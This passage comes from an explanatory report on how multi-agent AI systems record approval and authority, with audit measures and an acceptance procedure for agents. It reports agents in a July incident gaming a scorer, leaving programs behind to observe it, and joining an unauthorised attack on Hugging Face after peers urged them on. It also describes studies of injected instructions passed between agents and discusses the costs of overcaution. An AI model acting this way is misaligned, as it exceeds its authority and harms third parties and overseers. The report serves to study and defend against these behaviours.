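| AgentEnsemble | The delegating agent's role, and the depth | None | Three levels by default; optional caps and checks |
| Claude Code agent teams | Messages carry a label showing that they come from another session and not the user | None described | Only the lead can add teammates; an optional check can block a new task |
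| Agent2Agent protocol | Whether a message came from the client or the server | None | None in the task itself |
| Warhol's 16 agents | The agent that created the task | None | Half the agents can delegate; a short queue; a time limit |

None of the four includes a principal's approval in the task record. Claude Code comes closest in practice because a person answers its permission prompts, but those prompts cover particular actions, so the user may approve a command without having approved the task that led to it. If the user has turned on the team feature, which is experimental and off by default, Claude can also form a team without being asked.

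Warhol's system scores each result and skips an agent's next task after three poor results in a row. This may save money, but an agent would still score well for excellent work that nobody had approved.

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is meant for agents from different organisations. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). One agent, the client, sends work to another, the server. The client can follow the task's progress but can't see the server's tools, memory or plan, so it can't find out for itself where the work went next.

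Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of an A2A task: an identifier, an optional identifier for the conversation it belongs to, its status, its results, a history of messages, and space for custom data. There is no field for a parent, budget or expiry date. The label "ROLE_USER" marks messages sent from the client to the server. The client may be another agent, so an auditor could easily mistake an agent's message for a person's.

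A2A Project's *Life of a Task* describes agents that negotiate the scope of work through messages before they create a task, so the scope isn't in a fixed field either. Two agents can reach a clear agreement this way, but neither can approve the work on a principal's behalf.

In A2A, an agent that needs approval for more authority pauses its task and explains why. If its client is also an agent, the client can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout has become slow and fix it if that is safe. The agent brings in a specialist agent, which asks to restart the payment service. Both agents pause their tasks, and the engineer sees the proposed restart alongside her original request.

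The protocol doesn't define what the engineer's answer covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it. Pausing a task doesn't authorise anything, and an agent must not assume that an approval it gets during one pause covers later messages on the same task. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, proposes a signed record listing the engineer, the chain of agents, the task, the one permitted action and an expiry time. Such records would provide a real approval trail, but AGNTCY doesn't issue them yet.

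It also proposes that the client state which actions and resources it expects the work to involve. A2A messages currently have no field for this, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. The statement would limit what the receiving agent may do without granting it new rights, and the agent would refuse or pause if the message asked for more than the statement covered.

Designers can record approvals on their own boards without waiting for a standard. AgentEnsemble and A2A both have space for custom data, Claude Code can run a check whenever an agent creates a task, and Warhol's operator could add a column to a database. It is harder to stop agents from filling in the approver themselves.

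### How long approval takes

At two minutes each, reviewing all 120 assignments would take Mara four hours. She could probably have repaired the export herself in that time. If the board showed her only the tasks that add a resource, tool or recipient, and there were 12 of these, her review would take 24 minutes.

The narrower review misses several kinds of problem:

- An agent uses approved files and tests for unapproved work, such as the tester's search of the refund module.
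- An agent that may read one invoice reads 50,000.
- Two permitted tasks that are harmless alone do damage together.
- An agent leaves a new recipient out of the record, either by mistake or because it misunderstood the field.

The last problem is smaller if the board also checks the record against the agents' tool calls. Handling the others requires someone who understands the job.

The narrow review misses more out-of-scope tasks than the full one. In the earlier example, about 8.3 of the 120 assignments were out of scope. As a rough calculation, suppose half of these add a resource, tool or recipient, and Mara catches 90% of the out-of-scope tasks she reads. Ignoring any effect on later tasks, the full review leaves about 0.8 out-of-scope tasks and the narrow one leaves about 4.6.

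But few people read as carefully after three hours as they do at the start. If Mara's full review caught only 45% of the problems, it would do no better than the narrow one and would still take ten times as long. The 50% and 90% figures are guesses, so a designer should replace them with results from a trial in which someone plants a few out-of-scope tasks and counts how many the reviewer finds.

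Mara can improve the narrow review by adding the three tasks at the top of the job, where mistakes spread furthest, and ten others chosen at random. She would then review 25 tasks in 50 minutes. If four of the remaining tasks are out of scope, the random sample has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Over many jobs, though, the random samples would show whether the narrow review is missing a lot.

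Approvals also add waiting time. If a chain needs approval at four levels, and Mara takes an hour to answer each time, the job waits four hours even though she does only eight minutes of work. The board can shorten the wait by grouping proposals and prompting her about foreseeable needs at the start. Each proposal should show the original approval, the change and the likely consequence together, as in AGNTCY's example. Without them, two minutes probably isn't enough for her to decide.

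### Auditing the board

After a job, or every month on a busy board, someone who didn't run the work should check four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Complete approval trails | Share of started tasks whose parent links lead to a principal's valid approval that covers the work | Anything below 100% |
| Depth reached | The longest chain of parent links in each job | At the limit in most jobs, or ever beyond it |
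| Changed purpose | Share of sampled tasks that don't serve the job the principal approved | More than one or two in a sample of 30 |
| Time to stop | Time from a person's order to the last action by any agent | Longer than an agent needs to do something irreversible |

The thresholds are judgements, since the documentation of the four systems gives no normal values. Jobs with serious consequences should have stricter ones.

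If 108 of 120 tasks have a complete trail, the score is 90%, but the other 12 ran without anyone's approval, and the auditor should find out what they could access. Even a perfect score can be misleading if the software enters Mara's name by default. Approvals given within seconds of each other, or while she was asleep, suggest that it does. The auditor can test the board by posting a harmless task with no approval and seeing whether an agent can claim it.

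A perfect score also doesn't cover work that never went on the board. The auditor should compare the tasks with the agents' tool calls and messages and look for actions that match no task. Ghumare explains that a client in A2A can list and filter only the tasks it is allowed to see. An auditor who uses the planner's account may therefore miss everything that happened on Jon's side.

Delegations refused for exceeding the depth limit matter as well as the maximum depth reached. AgentEnsemble records each refusal as a failed delegation. One such failure probably doesn't matter, but 30 in a small repair suggest that the agents are splitting the work too finely or can't do what they have been given. A depth of zero is suspicious if the agents were clearly working together, because they may be arranging the work in private messages.

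The auditor measures changes of purpose by reading a random sample of tasks and checking whether finishing each one would help with the job the principal approved. If that job is to repair an export, a task to run a test passes because it helps with the repair, even though its own purpose is different. The auditor should compare each task with the original approval as well as with its parent task, to catch gradual drift. If 6 tasks in a sample of 30 fail, the true share could be from about 10% to nearly 40%. Even 10% would be a reason to narrow the agents' instructions before the next job.

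Measuring how long the agents take to stop requires a drill, because logs from ordinary jobs don't show it. A person orders the agents to stop without warning while they are busy, and the auditor finds the last action any agent took, including requests that outside services completed afterwards. The slowest agent's stopping time matters more than the average. If five agents each act every ten seconds and need 30 minutes to stop, they can take 900 more actions after Mara tells them to stop.

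## Which assignments an agent should accept or refuse

Credentials and board rules can't stop an agent from using approved tools for an unapproved purpose, and an audit may find such work only after the agent has done it. The agent that receives an assignment is often the only one that reads it before the work starts, so it has to judge what those controls can't check.

That judgement is weak protection, since an agent can misread a task and its copies may make the same mistake. Mara should therefore use it alongside the technical limits and never rely on it alone to protect customer data.

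### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave and use it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking, called the chain of command, as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order since September 2025 has been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, while guidelines are defaults that instructions at any higher level can override.

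This order of authority does not include peers. An agent usually receives a peer's message as tool output or quoted text, which has no authority by default, so the agent should treat any instructions in it as information. If the coder writes "drop the currency tests", the tester learns what the coder wants but has no duty to do it.

A user or developer can give such a source authority, and the model may sometimes infer that they have. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This makes sense for a file in Mara's repository that explains how to run the tests, but it is harder to apply to peer agents. If Mara tells the tester to work with the coder, she presumably wants it to act on the coder's messages about test runs, but not on a message about the refund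 module.

OpenAI added two principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should act only within the actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, much as a consultant works within a contract. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The edition's summary of changes covers teenagers, false premises and honesty about capabilities. It doesn't mention other agents, though it refers to small changes that it doesn't list.

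Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. An agent can fill one of these roles. For example, when one copy of Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user. Any other agent is a non-principal, and Claude should treat its instructions as information.

The constitution also says that if an agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action. This follows the attenuation rule, under which authority can't grow as it passes down a chain. Claude should check important approvals against other information, especially for harmful or irreversible actions, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. It should also refuse to go along with a group of agents that is drifting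 towards something its principals wouldn't want, even if they are copies of Claude.

Models don't always follow these documents. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These rates cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so compliance with the rules on tool outputs could be higher or lower.

### Experiments on following peers

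*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would run a malicious program on the computer they controlled. Of 17 models, 7 ran it when the attacker put the instruction directly in the prompt, and 14 ran it when another agent made the same request.

The size of this gap is uncertain. A later version of the paper tested 18 models and reported that 17 gave in to the direct instruction and all 18 gave in to the peer. With 17 already giving in to the direct instruction, the gap could be at most one model. Both versions count how many models an attacker could compromise, not how often each model complies. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

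An agent may also carry out a harmful instruction because another agent passes it on in a form that looks more trustworthy. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov placed hostile text in files and web pages that one agent read and reported to a coordinator. The coordinator then sometimes directed a third agent to run harmful code. The attack worked even with agents that refused direct harmful requests.

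Agents can be too compliant with people as well. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and control of a computer. The documented failures included agents obeying people who weren't their owners. The study was exploratory and didn't measure how often this happened, but it suggests that part of the problem is that agents readily help whoever asks.

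Other experiments test whether models follow a group. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models reasoning questions after showing them other agents' answers. The models tended to change correct answers to match a wrong majority. Instructions to reflect on the answer reduced the effect. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, some executors similarly took a forbidden action after a hand-off that presented the matter as something the agents had agreed on.

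These studies used attacks, quiz questions and invented approvals. They support a rule that neither a peer's request nor a group's agreement counts as approval, but they don't measure how often an agent accepts an ordinary task just outside its scope.

### Why the July agents may have followed their peers

Some of the July agents treated peers' messages as orders. Training in collaboration may explain this, but that hypothesis is based on one OpenAI researcher's remark to Wijk and colleagues, and no published test supports it.

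If every assignment in training comes from a legitimate lead and the agent is rewarded for completing it, the agent plausibly won't learn to check whether a sender has the right to assign work, because checking would not increase its reward.

Training could also have had this effect without anyone intending it. Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If agents that followed a peer's tip scored better, training would have reinforced the habit, but whether this happened is unknown.

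A few agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the internal research model, but they don't provide a clean comparison because OpenAI also trains its leading models to collaborate.

Shared incentives are a simpler explanation. Many agents had impossible tasks and wanted the same information about the scorer, so an assignment from a peer often served the recipient too. In the sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, the analysis classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking task solutions or other agents' records.

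Some agents weighed their own interests before they helped. The agent that first suggested leaving programs behind to observe the scorer deleted its own minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its result too high. Blind obedience doesn't explain that decision. But another agent, with a very large budget left, agreed to end its run early for an experiment that would help only others. It had reasoned that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. Incentives explain why the sacrifice seemed small, but not why the agent valued the benefit to others at all.

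Group identity might affect which assignments an agent accepts. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* points out that some agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". It cites research by Douglas and colleagues, who found that a model's idea of what it is can shift during a conversation and change its behaviour. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm may come to see itself as a member, defer to the group's assignments, and write similar messages that influence the next reader.

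The evidence for this is a small number of excerpts that OpenAI chose for a presentation, and other agents used more neutral terms. A commenter on the post suggests reciprocity instead, meaning that agents help others in the hope of getting help back. The author accepts that reciprocity fits at least one excerpt better. But it does not easily explain why some agents helped just before their runs ended, when nobody could repay them, and Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades.

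Rao, in an AI-assisted newsletter essay, retells a case from OpenAI's report that looks more like obedience. An agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. A peer then posted GO with a deadline, and the agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Its incentives seem not to have changed with the message. But either a habit learned in training or a sense of belonging to a group could explain this, so the case doesn't show which was responsible.

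Reading more of the agents' reasoning may not settle the matter, because what a model writes can differ from what drives its behaviour. Rao suggests changing the words and checking whether the actions change. The same approach could test all four explanations.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training to collaborate | Train two copies of a model, only one of them on collaborative tasks | The copy with that training accepts more assignments from peers that have no right to give them |
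| Shared incentives | Give each agent a task that it can solve alone | Agents mostly stop accepting work that doesn't help them |
| Group identity | Replace "swarm" and "collective" with neutral words in the messages | Agents accept fewer assignments |
| Reciprocity | Tell agents that their runs will end before anyone can repay them | Agents help less |

More than one explanation could be right, and they could reinforce each other. For example, a group identity might matter only in models with collaborative training. Researchers would therefore have to test these changes together as well as separately.

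Researchers could get clues more easily from the existing transcripts. Wijk and colleagues' largest dataset had 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so researchers could compare how often each model accepted work outside its task. They could also check whether agents began to use group language before or after they first followed a peer. The forum post proposes a similar comparison between agents that used group language and agents that didn't.

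OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted research access to it. This prevents another incident with that model but makes it harder to find out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI also found, in a preliminary result, that attacks became much rarer with its product instructions and software, but this doesn't separate the effect of obedience to peers from other causes. Anthropic's rule against following a drifting group predates the attack.

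Even without the answer, Mara can label each message with the sender's role, let agents report without penalty that a task is impossible, and avoid names like "swarm" in her instructions. These measures take little effort, and each addresses a different explanation.

### An acceptance procedure

An agent can work through five questions when it receives an assignment or a request:

1. *Whose work is it?* The agent identifies the principal whose job the task would serve, who may not be the principal of the agent that sent it. If it can't identify one, it asks the sender and doesn't start.
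2. *Does the approval trail reach that principal?* The agent looks for the approval in a record that other agents can't alter. It also checks whether the sender may direct it. If not, the message is a request, which it may accept only if the work falls within an approval it already has.
3. *Is the task within scope?* The agent compares the task with the principal's own words, including the purpose. It can accept a task that is clearly inside and should decline one that is clearly outside. The next question is only for tasks that could be either.
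4. *Would the principal object?* If the principal would almost certainly be content, and the action is cheap and easy to undo, the agent can go ahead and record why. Otherwise it asks.
5. *Who can answer?* The agent asks the principal or a person the principal has named. Other agents can supply facts but can't approve anything. While it waits, the agent continues with other approved work.

An agent can use the fourth question to interpret an unclear approval, but not to override a clear limit. Otherwise any agent could extend its own authority by imagining that its principal would approve.

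Most messages need little scrutiny. If the coder asks the tester to rerun the export tests on one invoice, the tester can see that the work serves Mara's repair and falls within its own assignment. An agent can also accept part of a message. If the coder writes "rerun the export tests, then check the refund module", the tester can run the tests and decline to check the refund module.

An agent that refuses an assignment should tell the sender what is missing and who could supply it. For example, it could reply, "I can't check the refund module because Mara approved only the export repair. The planner can ask her." This is more useful than "not authorised", which may lead the sender to reword the request and try again.

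### A harmless favour outside the scope

While testing the export, the tester notices a spelling mistake on the refund page and asks the coder to correct it. The coder can edit that file, the change would take seconds, and Mara would probably be pleased.

The coder should decline and add the mistake to its report for Mara. The repair is her work and the assignment can be traced back to her, but correcting the refund page is clearly outside what she approved, even though she would probably agree to it. The downside of waiting is that a misspelled word stays on the page until somebody approves the correction.

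The coder has reason to decline even a one-word correction to the refund page, though this may seem pedantic and many human colleagues would just make it. Whoever reviews the repair expects changes to the export, and would have to work out why the refund page changed too. Other software may also depend on the text, for instance if a test looks for that exact wording. And if the coder accepts every favour that seems harmless, nobody will have decided how many it may do or how large they may become.

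If Mara wants her agents to do small favours, she can approve them in advance. For example, she could allow corrections to visible text in her own repository, up to five per job, each listed separately for review. The coder would then know that the same request was within scope.

### An urgent safety fix with no one to approve it

Suppose the tester finds that the live export is sending 50 invoices to the wrong customers every ten minutes, and tells the coder to switch it off immediately. Mara is on a plane and Priya isn't answering. The coder has permission to switch the export off, because a setting in the repository controls the live system.

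The coder has the authority to check the claim, stop any of its own work that might be contributing to the fault, and alert everyone who could act, including whoever runs the live system. It should do all three, starting with the check, since the tester could be looking at test data.

Switching off the live export is harder to justify. Mara approved a repair, and stopping all invoices could also do damage, for example if customers depend on them to pay on time. But if the coder waits two hours, 600 more invoices may go to the wrong people. This seems to favour stopping the export, which is reversible, because no one can take back a customer's details once a stranger has read them. OpenAI's principle of preferring reversible actions also favours stopping, but it governs how an agent acts within its scope and doesn't enlarge that scope.

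Without an emergency rule, the coder should keep trying to reach a person and leave the live system alone. That is probably the worse result in this case, but it is the safer general policy. An agent allowed to exceed its authority in an emergency can be wrong about whether there is one, and any peer can try to use that permission by calling a message urgent.

Mara can avoid the problem by writing the emergency rule in advance. She could allow any of her agents to switch the export off, but never on, once the agent has confirmed that real customers are receiving wrong invoices. The agent would have to alert Priya immediately and could make no other change, such as deleting messages from the mail system, installing its own fix or changing anyone's password.

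The rule is useful only if alerts reach someone. When a few of the July agents considered reporting what they saw, they had no obvious person to tell. Mara should give her agents an address that a person monitors, and a second contact in case that person doesn't respond.

### A peer's claim that "the owner approved this"

The tester asks the operations agent for 200 customer records and adds, "The owner approved this." The tester may believe it, since Mara, who owns the invoice repository, did approve the repair.

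But the records are Jon's responsibility, so her approval isn't enough. The operations agent should treat the sentence as a claim and look for the approval in a record that the tester can't write to. If it finds none, it should ask Jon rather than the tester, because the tester can only repeat what it already believes.

Suppose the record does contain a joint approval from Mara and Jon. It covers one copy of 20 masked records, and the tester has asked for 200 without mentioning masking. The tester's claim was true, but the task goes beyond the approval. The operations agent can offer the 20 masked records and refuse the rest.

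The answer would be the same if the planner sent the message. The planner may direct the tester within Mara's scope, but it can't approve a use of Jon's data. If it says the use is approved, that is also only a report that someone approved it.

### The cost of refusing too much

An agent that refuses every request is safe but useless. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests from its peers, 95 legitimate and 5 outside its scope. If it refuses 80% of the bad requests and 10% of the good ones, it refuses four bad requests and nine or ten good ones. This may be a good trade if the bad requests involve customer data, but a poor one if they involve spelling.

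Refusals also add up along a chain of agents. If each of four agents independently refuses 5% of legitimate tasks, about 19% of jobs that need all four will stall. People may respond to this overcaution by removing the checks, giving every agent broader permissions, or approving everything by habit, which can make the whole system less safe.

For tasks whose scope is unclear, a simple comparison can tell an agent when to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the principal would object, *L* the loss if she does, and *c* the cost of asking her. The agent should ask when

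*p* × *L* > *c*

If interrupting Mara costs $5 and there is a 2% chance that she would object to a $10 test run, the expected loss from not asking is 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. If the same 2% chance applied to a $20,000 mistake, the expected loss would be $400, so the agent should ask.

The agent shouldn't use this formula for work it knows is out of scope. Some of the July agents weighed the pros and cons quite carefully before they joined an attack they knew no one had authorised. An agent trying to finish its task may also underestimate *p*, so Mara should set the values for common cases herself.

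She can measure both kinds of error before relying on the procedure. In a test system with no real data, she could plant 20 requests that the agent should accept and 20 that it should refuse, and mark some of the second group as urgent or already approved. Because 20 is a small sample, an agent that refuses all 20 bad requests could still accept up to about 14% of similar ones in ordinary use.
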